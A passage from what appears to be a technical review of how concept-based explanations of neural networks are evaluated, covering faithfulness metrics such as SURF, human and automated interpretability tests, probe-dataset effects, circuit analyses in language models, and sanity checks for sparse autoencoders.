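where z_ik is the activation of the class's kth concept and α_ik is its importance. The network's output layer already has this form. Apart from a constant, its score for class i is w_i·h, which equals ‖w_i‖ times the inner product of h with a direction of length 1. We can therefore read the layer as an explanation with one concept per class, whose importance is ‖w_i‖.

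SURF measures two errors:

- The *score error* is the average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all images and classes.
- The *probability error* is the average over images of ½·Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|, where p_i and p̂_i are the probabilities computed from the two sets of scores.

The probability error is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. It lies between 0 and 1 for any classifier, but it mostly reflects the predicted class. The score error weights all classes equally, but its scale differs between networks, and it can be large even when the surrogate's probabilities match the network's. For example, adding 3 to every class score changes no probability but gives a score error of 3.

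Researchers who train SAEs usually report the reconstruction error or the change in the model's loss. Some report a KL divergence between outputs, which is the quantity FACE minimises. Kumar and Ahuja accept these measures for comparing SAEs but argue that a single value is hard to interpret.

SURF penalizes importances that rank the concepts correctly but don't reproduce the model's output when used as weights. In the running example, the importances are the output weights, 2 and 1, so the surrogate gives 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. CRAFT would instead report Sobol indices, which are about 0.94 and 0.06 here, and the sum would be about 1.94. SURF would then measure an error of about 3, even though the ranking and the concept activations are correct. If Sobol indices aren't meant to be used as weights, the explanation gives the reader no rule for computing the output from the activations and importances.

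### Randomised explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose ranking by faithfulness was known in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. The perfect explanation was the network's output layer, with one direction and one importance per class. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions too. A good measure should give zero error for the perfect explanation and a larger error after each replacement.

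| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP: same class predicted | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ConceptSHAP: probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE: same class predicted | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE: probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF: same class predicted | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

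ICE's test doesn't use importances, so it gave random importances a perfect result. It can check the concepts, but not the explanation as a whole. The middle column also shows that predicting the same class as the network is weak evidence of faithfulness. With random importances, SURF's surrogate chose the network's class for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

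ConceptSHAP's test rated a completely random explanation above a perfect one. The perfect explanation probably scored only 9.0% because of how the mapping was trained. The network has 2,048 units and only 101 classes, so unless the output weights are linearly dependent, there is a vector u for which w_i·u = ‖w_i‖ for every class. Multiplying a class's single concept activation by u gives a latent vector with exactly the right score for that class. The two-layer network that Kumar and Ahuja trained as the mapping didn't find this solution. The definition of the completeness score doesn't explain the low result, because it assumes the best possible mapping.

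The 97.6% is harder to justify. The mapping can probably learn which values of a random activation are typical of each class and use them to pick the right class. Its scores were off by 168 points on average, but the right class usually ranked first. This resembles the finding that a classifier trained on enough random directions can do nearly as well as one trained on real concepts.

SURF passes the check partly because Kumar and Ahuja wrote the perfect explanation in exactly the form that SURF adds up. An explanation can also get a perfect result and still be useless. This one is true, but in words it would only be "the zebra score is high because activity along the zebra direction is high".

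### Seven methods with five concepts each

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts without labels. Each method could use five concepts per output (five subspaces for MCD and HU-MCD). SAEs share their concepts across classes, so the researchers gave the SAE a dictionary of 505 concepts and let five be active at a time. They found the concepts on training images and tested them on new ones. The table shows the results for the Caltech-101 network, with the fully random explanation from the previous check in the last row.

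| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. ICE nearly always predicts the same class as the network but misplaces 63% of the probability. Four of the seven methods have a larger score error than the random explanation, which tends to produce scores near zero.

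The ranking of the methods changed with the task. In a network that detects facial attributes, MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of attributes and the SAE's on 81.9%. CRAFT's agreed on only 19.6%, far below chance, probably because CRAFT's activations and Sobol indices are never negative, so their products can never count as evidence against an attribute. In a third network, which estimates a person's age, the SAE's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years.

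The SAE also had the lowest probability error on two older image classifiers, but Kumar and Ahuja report much less agreement there. For VGG11, the SAE's score error was only 0.47, but its probability error was 0.567 and it changed the predicted class for more than a third of the images. Small score errors can greatly alter the probabilities and change the predicted class when several classes have similar scores.

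One of the two reasons Kumar and Ahuja suggest for the poor results is that most of these methods learn a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. Concepts learned from zebras may describe zebras well, but SURF also uses them to compute a zebra score for a photograph of a piano. ConceptSHAP and SAEs avoid this problem by sharing concepts across classes. MCD and HU-MCD learn separate concepts for each class, but each concept is a subspace, so five of them can describe more of h than five single directions.

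The other reason is that most methods don't require the concept contributions to add up to the network's scores. ConceptSHAP is designed only for accurate predictions. For ICE, MCD and HU-MCD, the sum is correct only when it includes a residual that people can't interpret. The benchmark left out MCD's residual for this reason.

Allowing more than five concepts didn't help every method. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Zhang and colleagues had found that ICE's fidelity rose with the number of concepts, both in the predicted class and in the correct class's score, but they didn't measure errors in the other classes' scores. Both results would make sense if extra concepts help describe images of their own class but do little for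 other classes.

HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although the HU-MCD paper had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test. These comparisons don't measure interpretability, so the top-ranked method could still produce concepts that nobody understands. SURF also applies only to the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum of h. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending it to earlier layers for future work.

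### The network's own layers as the surrogate

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that ĥ should go through the network's remaining layers because h goes through those same layers. Only the input changes, so any error in the output must come from the reconstruction. If we replaced these layers with a simpler formula, we couldn't tell whether the concepts or the formula caused the error.

At the final layer, this reply is stronger than Kumar and Ahuja's criticism suggests. Because the output layer is linear, applying it to the reconstruction gives a constant plus the sum of z_k(w·d_k), which is SURF's sum with importances w·d_k, apart from the constant. Kumar and Ahuja count about 614,000 arithmetic operations for ICE's surrogate and 200 for SURF's, but multiplying D by w once in advance removes the difference. Their complaint about hidden computation applies to ConceptSHAP's trained mapping,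 not to a linear reconstruction at the last layer. Their other complaints still stand, since ICE's test doesn't check the importances that the reader sees and measures the score error for only one class.

At an earlier layer, the two kinds of test can give opposite results. In the network from the previous section, the score is 10·z₁z₂, so both concepts must be active. If the concepts reconstruct h exactly, the explanation passes the reconstruction test, but no fixed importances can reproduce the score. If each activation is 0 or 1, the best fit gives both concepts an importance of about 3.3. The surrogate then predicts 3.3 when one concept is present and 6.7 when both are, while the true scores are 0 and 10.

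Kůr and colleagues separate these questions by defining the *model completeness error*, the smallest error that any function of z could achieve in reproducing the network's output. Unlike ConceptSHAP's score, it compares the surrogate with the network rather than with the true labels. Running the network on the reconstruction is one such function, so its output error is at least this minimum, and the reconstruction error limits how large that output error can be. A low error on the reconstruction test is therefore good evidence that the concept activations retain the information needed to reproduce the network's output, but it doesn't show that a reader could work out the output from them.

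### Keeping or removing the top concepts

*Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* combine surrogate tests with deletion. The experimenter first computes a class score from the full reconstruction, then computes it again with only the k most important concepts, and once more with those k removed:

sufficiency = average of (full score − score with only the top k) / |full score|

comprehensiveness = average of (full score − score without the top k) / |full score|

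A low sufficiency value is good, despite the name, because it means the top concepts nearly reproduce the score by themselves. A high comprehensiveness value means the score depends on the top concepts. In the running example, concept 1 contributes 4 of the 5 points, so its sufficiency is 0.2 and its comprehensiveness is 0.8. Researchers apply similar tests to circuits, which are sets of a network's own components.

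Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used these measures on a dictionary that several networks share. An ordinary SAE describes one network, so its features can't be compared directly with another network's. Their method works as follows:

1. A fixed random projection turns the latent vectors of each network into vectors h′ with 768 coordinates.
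2. A single encoder, the same for all networks, computes 6,144 SAE features, at most 32 of them active for each image patch.
3. A learned gate γ, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, divides the feature's activation between a shared dictionary and a private dictionary for that network.

The reconstruction is

ĥ′ = (γ ⊙ z)D_shared + ((1 − γ) ⊙ z)D_private

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training also encourages different networks to activate the same shared features on the same image.

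Zhu and Luo trained the dictionary on three vision models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The shared part alone explained about 54% of the variance in the latent activations, and both parts together explained 60%. An ordinary SAE for a single network explained 71%, so sharing reduces accuracy. The shared dictionary also explained about half of the variance for CLIP, which the training hadn't included, when combined with a new input layer and private dictionary for that model.

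The faithfulness test used a linear classifier trained on each network's projected activations, then frozen and run on the reconstructions. Features were ranked by their contribution to the correct class's score. With only the top ten shared features, the classifier predicted the same class as with the full dictionary for 62–88% of images, depending on the network. Without those ten, it did so for 26–48%. The learned features did better than a dictionary of random directions on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

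The two measures are not independent, because the classifier and the decoders are linear. The score from the top features and the score from the rest add up to the full score, apart from the classifier's constant. When that constant is small and the full score is positive, sufficiency and comprehensiveness add up to about 1, so one determines the other. Both can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as some of Zhu and Luo's values did. In the running example, the units contribute 6 and −1, so the top unit has a sufficiency of −0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 1.2. These values look better than those of concept 1 only because keeping the top unit leaves out the evidence against the class.

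A larger problem is that Zhu and Luo use the prediction from the full reconstruction as their reference, rather than the prediction from the network's own activations, so the test doesn't penalize the dictionary for the 40% of the variance it misses. The linear classifier that makes the predictions also isn't part of the original networks. The test therefore shows that a few features dominate this classifier's predictions from the reconstructions, which is a narrower claim than that these features "faithfully explain model behavior".

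The accuracy results don't show that the shared reconstructions are faithful to any one network's activations. New classifiers trained on the reconstructions reached 86% accuracy on ImageNet, while classifiers trained on the projected activations averaged 76%. The reconstructions probably do better because they combine information from several networks, which makes them useful for classifying images. But a faithful copy of one network's activations shouldn't be easier to classify than the original.

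## Measuring whether people understand the units

An explanation can match the network exactly and still mean nothing to its reader. To find out whether people understand a unit or a learned direction, researchers mostly use one of three tests:

- **Prediction.** People see images that strongly activate a unit, then pick which of two new images also activates it.
- **Spotting an intruder.** People look for the one image that doesn't belong among a unit's top examples. Ghorbani and colleagues used this test on ACE's clusters.
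- **Rating.** People say how coherent or interpretable the examples look, as FaCT's volunteers did.

Unlike the other two tests, a rating has no right answer, so someone can feel sure of a unit's meaning and be mistaken. Like Network Dissection, all three tests usually cover only a unit's strongest activations.

### Units against learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used the prediction test to compare units with learned directions in a ResNet-50. Earlier evidence included a study by Bricken and colleagues in which one author rated 162 neurons and SAE features of a language model and found the features much more interpretable.

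Colin and colleagues took 80 units from 43 layers. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, used CRAFT to find ten directions in the layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. In each trial, a participant saw nine images with high activations and nine with low ones, then chose which of two further images belonged with the high-activation images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants were tested only on units and others only on directions.

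| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct for directions | Correct for units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Contrasting images from similar classes | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Synthetic images added to the photographs | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

In the basic design, participants could sometimes rule out one of the two choices without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the unit's low-activation images included monkeys, they could rule out a choice that showed a monkey. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore looked for low-activation images from the same classes as the high-activation ones, or from broader categories when they couldn't find enough. The gap between directions and units widened, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers consider the control only partly successful.

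These gaps are modest. Assuming that people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 58% of trials with units and 67% with directions in the first experiment, and in 52% and 70% in the second. In all three experiments, the advantage of directions was larger in deeper layers.

The design also favours the directions somewhat, because the researchers kept the most common of ten directions for each unit. The result shows that, for the images that activate a given unit, we can usually find a direction that is clearer than the unit, but not that a typical dictionary entry is clearer than a typical unit. Colin and colleagues call the test a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group images correctly without being able to say what the images share.

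In a revised version published in 2026, Colin and colleagues replaced the third experiment with one on VGG16. The directions won again, and the comparison between networks depended on what people looked at. ResNet-50 was the more interpretable network only when they looked at directions. To explain this, the researchers measured how closely each direction lies along a single unit:

alignment = (√d − ‖d_k‖₁/‖d_k‖) / (√d − 1)

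Here ‖d_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries and ‖d_k‖ is its length. In the two-unit example, the alignment is 1 for d₁ = (1, 0) and 0 for d₂ = (1, 1). ResNet-50's directions were less aligned with its units than VGG16's, so testing only the units underrates ResNet-50.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also favours directions over units. It compared the units of AlexNet with principal components and included a user study. Its result is compatible with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which units did better than random directions, because principal components, unlike random directions, are fitted to the data.

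### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a measure of image similarity based on the activations of a separate network. They tested it on the same choices between two images that people had faced in an earlier experiment on units. The measure agreed with people reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 (up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not in the later ones.

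They therefore confined their main comparison to an early layer with 256 units, in a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. They scored each unit or direction by the average similarity of its top five images. Directions from k-means scored higher than the units and higher than directions from PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. The score's scale is arbitrary, so we can't tell how much difference a person would notice. In a simulated version of the prediction test, the k-means directions improved most on the units when similar images were those with the same average colour, and less when they were those of the same class. The human data covered only units, so they don't confirm the scores of the k-means directions.

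For language models, the usual substitute is the *automated interpretability score*, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads examples with their activations and writes an explanation. Then the same model or another uses the explanation to predict the activations on new examples. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are no help.

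In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted this score to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. The explainer received the captions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images. The simulator then predicted the activations for the other five and for five random images from their captions alone.

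One of their examples shows that an explanation can score high despite not matching some of the activations. A feature was explained as responding to green vegetation, and the explanation scored 0.76. But the explainer's own examples included a square captioned as blue and white sky, with an activation of 6 out of 10, as high as that of a green leaf. The simulator also predicted 9 for a square of grass whose true activation was 5. Correlation doesn't penalise predictions that are all too high by the same factor.

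A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of what the neuron does to the output, and says the second kind needs a different evaluation method. A language model may also succeed where people fail, or the reverse.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked this last point with 16 people, after excluding others whose explanations were missing or too vague. They explained two features, one for branches and one for water, then predicted activations on a three-point scale. The participants' average score was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the participants' scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features have an obvious meaning, so the study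 can't show whether the score is reliable for obscure ones.

### High reconstruction, low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the score to SAEs with 12,288 features, trained on image patches from three vision models and three datasets. One type, the matching pursuit SAE, picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is left of h. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of model and dataset.

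| SAE | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Mean automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All of these SAEs reconstruct h well, but none has a high score. Captions that leave out visual detail could account for part of this. Sparsity doesn't predict the score in any simple way, since the TopK SAEs are sparser than the ReLU ones but score lower.

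They also compared a ReLU SAE with the raw units of DINOv2 on photographs of birds. Besides the automated score, they used a monosemanticity score, which averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature.

| Layer | Automated score: SAE | Automated score: units | Monosemanticity: SAE | Monosemanticity: units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
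| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

SAE features did better on the automated score, and units did slightly better on monosemanticity. Neither comparison is strong evidence. The researchers scored the top 200 units but had to drop those whose true and predicted activations were all zero, which left only 19 units at layer 2 and 33 at layer 5. The SAE is also a poor representative of sparse dictionaries, because about 6,000 of its features are active on every patch at the final layer.

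The formula Chiaburu and colleagues give for the monosemanticity score penalises rare features because it divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. A feature that is fully active on 1% of images scores only about 0.0001 even if those images are identical, while a unit with an activation of 0.8 on nearly every image scores about 0.06 even if the average similarity is only 0.1. The units' slight lead may therefore reflect how often they are active.

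The results differ on which layers benefit most from learned directions. Colin and colleagues found the largest advantage in deep layers, while Klindt and colleagues found one in an early layer, where their similarity measure was most reliable. In DINOv2, the automated score shows no advantage at layer 2 and the largest advantage at layer 5. The human experiments deserve the most weight. They support a moderate advantage for learned directions in the deeper layers of convolutional networks, but the evidence here for vision transformers is much weaker.

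### The same network with different labelled images

All these tests start from a given set of examples. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that using a different set can change the explanation itself. To explain a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they used first ADE20k and then Pascal, two sets of labelled images (*probe datasets*) from the Broden collection.

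They tried three methods, and each gave very different results with the two datasets:

- A linear formula predicted the network's output from the true concept labels. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road.
- Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units. One unit was a detector for pool tables according to ADE20k and for horses according to Pascal.
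- The CAVs for 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1 between the datasets, although they detected the concepts well in both.

One likely cause is that concepts are common in one dataset and rare in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Polysemantic units might explain some of the changed labels, but the label from one dataset usually fell below the detection threshold in the other. The low similarity of the CAVs is less surprising, since CAVs can point in quite different directions even when only the random images change.

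Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This advice is hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell two sets of images apart, and such a classifier would at least show how much a probe dataset differs from the images to be explained.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

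Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the presence of a bed suggests that the network recognised the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this and compared how well a network can learn the concepts with how well it can learn the classes. They trained a linear classifier to detect each concept from the latent activations of a ResNet-18 and measured average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it. They adjusted the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable.

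The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. For each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the top five concepts scored lower than the class itself.

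Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If nine independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, since the scene network was trained on its classes, while the concept classifiers could use only an existing network's latent activations. Still, if a classifier can barely find a concept such as screen doors in the latent activations, a claim that the network relies on that concept needs separate evidence.

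### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online to use explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, participants marked which concepts were present. The explanation used their answers to score four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the prediction of the network's output. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

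| Explanation | Share of present concepts found | Network's output predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy. Perfect recognition of the concepts would have given 100%, because the researchers used only images for which the true labels led to the network's output. All the lost accuracy therefore came from people's mistakes about what was in the picture. Concepts were also barely better than examples, which took less time.

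Participants then saw how often explanations of different sizes matched the network, and chose the size they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these choices.

The limit is based mostly on what participants preferred. They predicted no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, and nobody tried the task with more than 32. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers might accept longer explanations in return for accuracy. But participants missed over 40% of the concepts at 32, so it seems unlikely that they could check several hundred.

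Dictionaries with tens of thousands of features can do better by this standard than their size suggests, because few of their features are active at once. If only 20 features are active, the reader can ignore the other 12,000 for that input. The software also computes the activations, so the reader doesn't have to find each concept in the image.

In practice, the number is often higher. The matching pursuit SAEs above have 100 active features per patch. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 16,000 features, of which 50 to 820 were active per token. At 50 per token, a 20-token sentence has 1,000 activations to explain. If an interface shows only the largest contributions, the explanation is incomplete.

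Sparsity also helps less when someone wants to understand the network as a whole. Each new input activates different features, and the reader has to learn what each one means. A list of active features also omits concepts whose absence affected the output, such as the missing stripes that kept a horse's zebra score low.

For a whole class, limiting the number of output weights helps more. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) replaces a network's last layer with one in which each class uses only a few units. For the class "quill" in a ResNet-50, these units seemed to detect a feather-like texture and the glass bottle in the background. The reader then has a short, fixed list of units for each class, but the number of lists still grows with the number of classes.

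### Interpretable features and useful features

People also use concept directions to steer a language model, by adding them to h while the model generates text. If an SAE's features are easy to understand, we might expect them to steer well. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

They measured interpretability with a simpler automated score, the share of new texts for which a language model correctly predicts whether the feature activates. How to interpret this score depends on how common the feature is in the test set. If 20% of the texts activate it, always answering "no" scores 0.8. To measure steering, they added a feature's direction to h and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is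 the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298 (Kendall's τ_b), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, the correlation was 0.54. It was −0.22 at 520 active features and −0.05 at 820, and neither value differed significantly from zero.

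A weak relationship makes sense because the automated score tests what activates a feature, which depends on the SAE's encoder, while steering tests what the feature's direction does to the output, which depends on the decoder. Steering scores were also low overall, with averages between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement in steering score was −0.07, so they concluded that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective features.

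Their result doesn't establish that, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 100%, so interpretability is unrelated to the improvement, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well.

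## Tests of learned concepts against neurons, random directions and raw vectors

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of computation, its reconstructions leave a residual, and its features change with the random seed. The features are therefore worth using only if they do something that simpler alternatives can't. Researchers have compared them with the network's own neurons, with SAEs whose parts stay random, and with classifiers and directions computed directly from h.

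### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by looking for circuits, which are sets of units that account for one of a model's behaviours. Smaller circuits are easier to read. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Some sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, and for each one the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

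Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers leave its units alone and fix all other units at their average activations. They then compute two ratios:

circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every unit fixed, and C̄ is the set of units outside the circuit. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit fixed, 4.6 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, and 1.2 with only the circuit's units fixed. Circuit faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, and circuit completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a circuit faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0, so a low circuit completeness is good, despite the name.

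Circuit completeness reveals omissions that circuit faithfulness does not. In the earlier network, either of two concepts is enough for a score of 10. If we remove concepts by setting them to 0, a circuit with only one of the two still produces the full 10, so its circuit faithfulness is 1. But the concept outside the circuit also produces 10 on its own, so circuit completeness is 1 instead of 0.

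Arora and colleagues scored each unit by its effect on m and chose those with the highest scores. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. When they used Integrated Gradients to compute the scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the outputs, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

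A circuit of MLP activations can be much smaller than a circuit of MLP outputs because each neuron affects many output coordinates. A neuron with activation a adds a·u to the block's output, where u is a fixed vector with thousands of entries. If agreement depends on that neuron, a circuit of activations can include it as a single unit. A circuit of outputs needs most of the coordinates in which u is large, and other neurons also contribute to each of these coordinates. This fits the researchers' explanation that only the activations have a privileged basis.

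Neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features, but the gap closed when the researchers switched to relevance patching (RelP), an attribution method that modifies the backward pass. RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the gating part of each activation function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. For example, when h = (3, 1), the output h₁h₂ is 3, but gradient-times-input attributes 3 to each unit, for a total of 6. Halving the gradient attributes 1.5 to each unit, which adds up to 3. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of Integrated Gradients needed ten. The researchers used RelP only to choose units and tested every circuit on the original model.

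With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness. SAE features from MLP outputs gained little from RelP, and those from the residual stream gained nothing. Arora and colleagues report that results on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusions.

The result is narrow in scope. It concerns MLP activations and gives no reason to prefer the raw coordinates of the residual stream. The SAEs came from a single published collection, trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream but not on the MLP activations themselves. The task was to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates. A small circuit may still be hard to read, since some of the 200 neurons may be polysemantic. When the researchers also traced connections between neurons, they needed around 100,000 of them to get circuit faithfulness above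 80%.

### Whether a task has one circuit

A circuit can pass both tests and still poorly explain how a model does the task. Each example might depend on different units, or every other task might depend on the same ones. In May 2026, Li and Subramani measured both problems on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

A task's circuit consists of the units whose attribution scores are in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of the task. A circuit is *consistent* if it contains most of the units that matter for a typical example. It is *specific* if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The ranges below cover two attribution methods, one of which is RelP.

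| Units | Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 78–89% | 1–5 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 4–5% | 27–29 percentage points |

Nearly every task uses the same attention heads and entire MLP blocks, so these components are too coarse to distinguish tasks. Neurons are fine-grained enough, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for the next.

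Li and Subramani tested SAE features on Gemma 2 2B and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Of an example's features, 17% were in the task's circuit, compared with 9% of its neurons. Most of that difference came from addition, where the figures were 41% and 4%.

The feature circuits contained 226 features on average and the neuron circuits 2,242 neurons, and removing either did about the same damage. Much of the difference in size comes from the selection rule, so the result may not contradict Arora and colleagues, who found neurons as sparse as SAE features. For neurons, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 240,000, or about 24,000. For SAE features, they took 10% of only those with a nonzero score, or about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The comparison shows that removing a few hundred features was enough to do this damage, but not that removing a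 few hundred well-chosen neurons would have done less.

A circuit for a whole task can omit the features that produce the answer, although an explanation of a single example could include them. In one task, the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something away, and has to name the person who receives it. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

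### SAEs with random parts

If an SAE's scores come from the concepts it has learned, an SAE that can't learn should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Their SAEs had 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 coordinates. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

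- With a **frozen decoder**, the concept directions are random, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move a little, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the vectors that detect each feature are random. The SAE learns the directions and how strong a signal must be to activate a feature.

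Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

The interpretability test is the simpler automated score that Wang and colleagues also used. Half of the texts activate the feature, so guessing gives 0.5. The probing test measures how accurately a single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment or a programming language. In the editing test, the experimenters copy selected features from "Tokyo" into "Paris". This should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

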